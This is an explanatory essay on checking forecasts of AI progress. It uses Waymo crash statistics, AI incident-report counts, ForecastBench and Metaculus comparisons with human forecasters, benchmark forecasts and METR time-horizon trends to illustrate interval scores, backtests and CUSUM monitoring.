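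Waymo's reduction in injury crashes depends on the city as well as the roads. It is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile in the areas of San Francisco where Waymo operates. If Waymo doubled its total mileage by adding miles only in Los Angeles, its overall reduction would drop from 82% to about 76% at current rates.

A forecaster can avoid these false trends by projecting the rate for each road type and city separately. Combining the projected rates using a fixed mix of roads and cities shows whether the driving is getting safer. A forecast of how many people will be hurt should instead use the mix and mileage expected at the target date.

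### A bet on a car to Philadelphia

In November 2010, the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet the writer Ryan Avent $500 about the state of driverless cars on the 16th birthday of Avent's daughter, in 2026. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent would win if a person without a licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, D.C., give an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three or four hours later. The car had to be commercially available, to buy or as a taxi, and nobody was allowed to help guide it from inside or remotely. Lee and Avent also named a judge in case of a dispute.

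The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. Waymo was selling driverless rides by then, but its freeway service covered only a few areas, none of them near that route. The result was easy to judge because the bet specified a precise journey. "Self-driving cars will be ready" would have been harder to judge, and so would the looser version in the notes to Lee and Ball's podcast *AI Summer*, that Avent's daughter would never need a driver's licence.

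One clause could still have been hard to apply, because Waymo's cars sometimes request information from a remote worker about a confusing situation. If Waymo had served the route, the judge would have had to decide whether answering such a request counts as helping to guide the car.

Lee won, but he was wrong to doubt that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. Waymo launched its fully driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. According to the podcast notes, he was "right for the wrong reasons", because he had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, while logistics and unusual situations on the road did more to slow Waymo down. That is slightly unfair to Lee, whose first argument in 2010 was that handling bad weather and other difficult conditions would take a lot of work.

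He also argued that the legal problems would follow the technical ones, because serious debate about the law would not begin until prototypes had safety records comparable to those of human drivers. But California allowed driverless taxis long before anyone could compare their death rate with that of human drivers. A forecaster who assumed that commercial service would require Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would have predicted it years too late.

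### When the number of reports rises

Counts of AI incidents look like a natural safety indicator, but they combine three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

A rise in any of them raises the count. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives 69 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. But Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

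Even the second series may exaggerate the improvement. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and the figure is now 82%. The methods have changed somewhat, but the figure should have risen much more if Waymo's driving had become ten times safer. Minor bumps may have become rarer, or Waymo may report fewer of them.

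Reporting rules determine what gets into the record. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes so minor that human drivers probably wouldn't report them. The insurance institute's researchers estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes a Waymo that was waiting at a red light when an SUV hit it from behind. Waymo had to report the crash because someone went to hospital.

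Large developers of the most advanced AI models now have similar duties. Since January 2026, California has required them to report certain serious safety incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Both rules can raise the number of known incidents even if AI systems do no more harm than before.

A forecaster can separate the two effects by looking at harms so serious that they would have become public even if companies hadn't reported them. Suppose reported incidents triple in a year, from 20 to 60, while these serious cases rise by 20% and use of AI grows by 50%. Then the harm rate has fallen by a fifth (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8), and the share of incidents that companies report has risen 2.5-fold (3 / 1.2). This calculation assumes that serious and minor harms change at the same rate. It is also very rough when there are only a handful of serious cases, since a rise from five to six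 could easily be chance.

Another check is to compare developers that the new rules cover with those they don't. If reports triple at the covered companies and stay flat at the others, the rules are the most likely cause of the increase, as long as use grew at a similar pace in both groups. Comparing California with New York is less helpful, because people use the same models in both states. From January, one incident may also produce a report in each state, so anyone adding up the two states' reports has to find and remove duplicates.

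When the definition of an incident changes, it helps to keep counting under the old one for a while, as with two versions of a benchmark. The forecaster should also date each incident by when it happened, because companies may report old cases when a reporting requirement takes effect.

The correction greatly changes a projection. Extending the threefold rise from 20 to 60 incidents gives 180 the next year and 540 the year after. If the share of incidents that companies report has stopped rising and only the underlying growth of 20% continues, the figures are 72 and 86.

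## Checking projections against what happened

Next year's incident count will show whether the projection of 180 or 72 was closer. Most projections give both a central date and an interval, and a forecaster can get one right and the other wrong.

The interval is the easier one to check. Outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 95% intervals about 19 times in 20, so one hit proves little, and anyone can get a hit by making the interval wide enough. Statisticians therefore use an *interval score*, which penalises width as well as misses:

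interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) · (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

U and L are the upper and lower ends of the interval. α is the probability the interval leaves out, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better. A 24-month interval that contains the outcome scores 24, while a 12-month interval that misses by one month scores 12 + 40 = 52.

An error in the central date is hard to judge without the lead time. Four months is a large error in a projection made six months ahead and a small one in a projection made ten years ahead. If the indicator hasn't reached the target yet, the forecaster can compare its current level with the level projected for today.

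Neither check shows whether the method was better than something simpler. For that, the forecaster needs a backtest, which fits the method to early data and scores it on later data:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the method / mean squared error of a straight line)

A skill of zero means the method did no better than the line, and a negative figure means it did worse.

### ForecastBench in October 2025

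The benchmark *ForecastBench* compares how well AI models and people predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are *market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from platforms where people have already put a probability on the event. The human standard comes from 39 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who answered one round of questions in July 2024.

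The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0. Because the newest models and the superforecasters answered different questions, the institute adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. It uses the squared error of the market price as the difficulty of a market question, and estimates the difficulty of a dataset question with a regression based on how other forecasters did.

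In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported forecasting scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). GPT-4, released two years earlier, had scored 0.131. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, the researchers projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They used the projection to comment on a disagreement between Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

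The remaining distance to 0.081 was short, so the choice of curve mattered less than usual. A straight line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 alone reaches that value in June 2026, and a curve that falls by a constant percentage each year reaches it in October.

The separate projections were June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions, both earlier than the combined projection. This is probably because different models led on each type of question (OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions), while a single model must do well on both to get a high combined score.

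The market series had a more serious problem because its prompts included the current market price, and GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Models that didn't see the prices were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 for those that did.

In January 2026, after the institute had opened the benchmark to outside teams, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the projection in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The central date was still November 2026, and the interval had shrunk from 25 months to 22. The gap had narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017, even though the best AI score was slightly worse, at 0.102 for an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 compared with GPT-4.5's earlier 0.101. The superforecasters' score must therefore have risen to about 0.085, although they had made no new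 forecasts. Adjusted scores shift as more questions resolve, so only scores published on the same day are safe to compare.

### Parity four months early

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI.

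| Questions | Projected in October 2025 | Projected in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI matched the superforecasters in May |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | Cassi's system moved ahead at the end of June |
| Both combined | November 2026 | November 2026 | "Likely" parity in July |

If July counts, the outcome fell inside both intervals, and the gap closed in nine months instead of the projected 13, about 1.4 times as fast. Silver and Cowen both expected it to take longer, though Cowen was off by only a few months. The line also did better than a survey the institute published in February 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in that survey expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.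 However, the survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, which is a higher bar than matching them, the subject of the July announcement.

The meaning of "parity" had also changed. In October it meant that a fitted line would reach the superforecasters' score. In July it meant that a statistical test didn't detect a difference between an AI system's accuracy and theirs. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. This kind of parity is easier to reach with less data, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. As with OpenAI's research intern, people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether AI had reached the target.

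The data are thinnest on market questions, where only 57 of the questions superforecasters answered have resolved. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' average score is 0.034 wide, which equals more than two years of AI progress at 0.015 a year, so nobody can tell to within a few months when AI matches superforecasters on those questions.

The systems had changed too. The October series came from the institute's own tests, which used simple prompts and no access to news. The leading systems in July searched for information and averaged forecasts from several models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. By that estimate, models with simple prompts would have reached parity around April 2027, five months after the central date but still inside the interval. The October projection looks good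 either way, but parity came early partly because of an improvement that the trend line didn't include.

### Objections to the result

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week after the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its criticisms are hard to dismiss. The human scores come from individuals who worked mostly alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in, and research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment also complains that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database.

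A fixed human score makes the projection easier to check because the target doesn't move. But matching that score can't show that AI now forecasts as well as the best human teams. The institute accepts that the statistical link between the 2024 forecasts and today's weakens over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another problem, raised by a superforecaster in the February survey, is that so many systems enter ForecastBench that one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If ten systems are equally good and their errors are independent, the top scorer will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. On market questions, the standard error for Cassi's system is about 0.009, so luck could make the leader look better by 0.014, nearly a year of progress. The real effect is smaller, because the systems answer many of the same questions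 and tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Luck also can't easily explain why 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions in preliminary results.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gave the most thorough examination of the copying of market prices. It analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions and tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The test is strict because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompts.

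Dominus also calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the older price. The leaderboard now uses an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 · (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

Copying the market price scores 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by just copying it. Most of the apparent skill on market questions comes from the price. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, so copying doesn't explain how Cassi's system caught up with them. The superforecasters and Cassi's system both seem to have improved on the same prices by a similar amount.

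In the same analysis, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index. A forecaster extending the series who had taken 80.3 as the target in April would have had the wrong target by August.

### Bots against professional forecasters

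Metaculus had the opposite problem with a series that showed no visible trend and then suddenly jumped. When it launched its FutureEval benchmark in February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass the combined forecast of its ordinary users by April 2026 and that of its professional forecasters (Pros) by mid-2027. The projection appears to be based on a leaderboard where every model gets the same prompt.

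FutureEval also includes tournaments in which developers enter bots with any tools they like. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten Pros. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
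| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The final interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December.

A straight line through the first four seasons falls by 14 points a year and gives about −30 for early 2026. The bots scored −1.25, so the projection was 29 points too low and got the direction wrong. The wide intervals were a reason to doubt the slope. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four seasons, in which case the decline was only noise. Projecting the average instead would also have missed the jump.

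The summer result doesn't show that the mid-2027 projection was too late. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The projection also seems to concern models with a standard prompt, while the tournament compares teams of specialised bots. If those bots drew level in summer 2026 and are nine months ahead of ordinary models, ordinary models should draw level around spring 2027, close to the projected date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the lag at about six months, which would move the date to around the end of 2026.

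### A mathematics benchmark that jumped

A much earlier set of forecasts was badly wrong in its first year. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%.

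The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. On the log-odds scale, the score had risen about four times as much as they predicted. Their central forecast for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and Minerva nearly reached it three years early.

Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. Had it published a day later, the official score would still have been about 7%, and the central forecast would have looked somewhat too high instead of far too low. Even allowing for that, the forecasters' distributions were too narrow. Few systems had attempted MATH by 2021, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that had no such limit, to forecast the 2026 score. The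 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

Progress was also faster than predicted on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, where AI scored about 68% rather than the predicted 57%, and somewhat faster on a video-recognition test. It was slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers resist pictures altered to fool them. The forecasters had underestimated capability and overestimated robustness, the indicator closest to safety. One robustness test is little evidence of a general pattern, but it gives some reason to doubt that safety will improve as fast as capability.

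The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 and explained his reasoning. By June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The MATH score fell within the Hypermind forecasters' range this time, but the MMLU result was again outside it. By 2025, the best models scored about 97% on a subset of MATH.

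### Three agent benchmarks a year ahead

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested their methods before using them. They compared six ways of predicting the best benchmark scores. Two went directly from training computation or release date to a score. The others first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score:

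ability = a + b · (release date or logarithm of computation)

score = σ(c · ability + d)

One measure of ability was *Elo*, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. The other, *PC-1*, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The researchers fitted each method to the earlier models in a set of 38 and tested it on later ones. The table gives the typical errors on frontier models, in percentage points.

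| Measure of ability | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With the direct curve from release date as the baseline, the date-based Elo method has a skill of about 0.42 and the PC-1 method about 0.57. The method that goes from computation to Elo has a skill of about −1.5, so adding a step can make a forecast much worse. Pimpale and colleagues chose the date-based Elo method because nearly all frontier models had Elo ratings, while many lacked the scores needed for PC-1. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

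In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted scores for January 2026. With the best available software around the model, the expected scores were 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76.5% on Cybench that autumn, about 10 points above the forecast, but with ten attempts at each task. These errors are similar to the 9.5-point error in the paper's backtest, which is respectable for forecasts made 11 months ahead.

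The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. That fits the Cybench result but not the SWE-bench one. They assumed in their formula that scores can reach 100%, so any faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified would make the forecast too high for scores near 100%.

The software around the model mattered as much as the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. That 29-point difference is larger than the 21-point gap between 33% and the 54% they forecast for simple setups in January 2026.

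The projected date for matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval will probably contain the true date, but its interval score can't be better than 93 months, the interval's width.

### Twenty-four hours by December

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The 20th percentile of the forecast was 15 hours and the 80th percentile was 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon at the time, at about five hours.

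Cotra's prediction stayed close to the longer trends. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), which revised it, explains that the 2019–2025 rate implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours, and that the median was higher because progress might have sped up. METR estimated that the time horizon on its original tasks had doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. Starting from Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, the 165-day rate gives 26 hours at the end of 2026, and the 109-day rate gives 62 hours, which was outside Cotra's central range.

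Five weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That was still below the forecast, but more than ten months remained. Cotra now thought a horizon of over 100 hours was likely by December, if anyone could measure it. Getting there from 12 hours in early February would require the horizon to double every 108 days.

The measurement that led to the quadrupled forecast was too noisy to show whether progress had sped up, as Lee pointed out, but the old median of 24 hours would have been too low under most readings of the data. At 131 days per doubling, Opus 4.6's central estimate grows to 68 hours by the end of the year, and even the 5.3 hours at the bottom of its interval grows to 30. The result stays below 24 hours only if the low estimate is combined with the slower rate of 196 days per doubling. Cotra also noted that, of 19 software tasks that would take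 a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

The case for 100 hours itself is weaker. It relied partly on the idea that an AI system able to do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by breaking them into shorter pieces. Cotra expected this to work only in part. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the limit of what METR's old task set could measure, so those tasks can't show whether the January or the revised forecast was closer.

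Bad starting data can also distort a check. Cotra had predicted annualised AI revenue of about $17 billion for the end of 2025, and the official answer was about $30.5 billion. The forecast started from a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, which may have actually been about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the higher figure would have given a prediction of about $24 billion, removing just over half of the error.

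### When to refit

Cotra changed the forecast after one surprising model. That was reasonable in that case but would be a poor general rule, because a forecaster who rebuilds the curve after every surprise fits noise. Never rebuilding it is also risky, since the forecaster may keep using a trend for years after it has stopped holding. Adding each new measurement and refitting the same curve is usually safe, but dropping old data or switching to another curve should require stronger evidence.

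One way to decide is the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring factory production. The forecaster freezes the old projection and keeps a running total of how far new measurements rise above it:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

Here z is the latest error divided by its usual size, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise, often 0.5. S starts at zero. Small random errors mostly cancel or fall within the allowance, while errors in the same direction accumulate. When S passes a chosen threshold, the forecaster investigates. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, is used to detect measurements below the projection.

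The next table applies this to METR's original seven-month trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, with a doubling time of 212 days and an assumed typical error of 0.6 doublings. The figure for GPT-5.2 is half of Opus 4.6's, based on Lee's comparison.

| Model | Projected horizon | Measured horizon | Error in doublings | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70 minutes | 94 minutes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
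| GPT-5 | 101 minutes | 138 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 142 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 144 minutes | 289 minutes | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 minutes | 6 hours | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 183 minutes | 12 hours | 2.0 | 6.0 |

With a common threshold of 4, the alarm sounds in February 2026, when METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. That was also when Cotra decided the January forecast was too low. Allowing for the unusually wide interval around Opus 4.6 lowers the final total to about 4.5, still above the threshold. The first three models were also above the line, but by so little that they barely raised the total.

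The threshold is a compromise between speed and false alarms. If the errors are independent and the old trend still holds, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 340 models, but it takes about eight models to detect a lasting shift as large as the usual error. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the delay to about four models but raises the false alarm rate to one in 39. The lower threshold is often better for a frontier series with only a few new records a year. A false alarm then takes an afternoon of checking the data, as long as the forecaster doesn't automatically change the curve in response.

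An alarm shows only that the projection no longer fits. The table's starting point could be too low, the tasks could have changed (METR measured the last two models on its revised set), or progress could have sped up. The forecaster should work out which of these happened before refitting the projection and resetting the total to zero.

When a forecaster revises a projection, the old version should stay on record. The AI Futures Project, for example, revised its dates several times in 2026. Judging a forecaster only on the latest version gives them credit for changes made after most of the uncertainty had gone. It is fairer to score the versions that were current at fixed points, such as two years, one year and six months before the target date.

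When the target date is close, the outcome depends mostly on which models companies are about to release and whether anyone will test them in time. The slope of the trend matters less, because a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by only about a quarter in six weeks.
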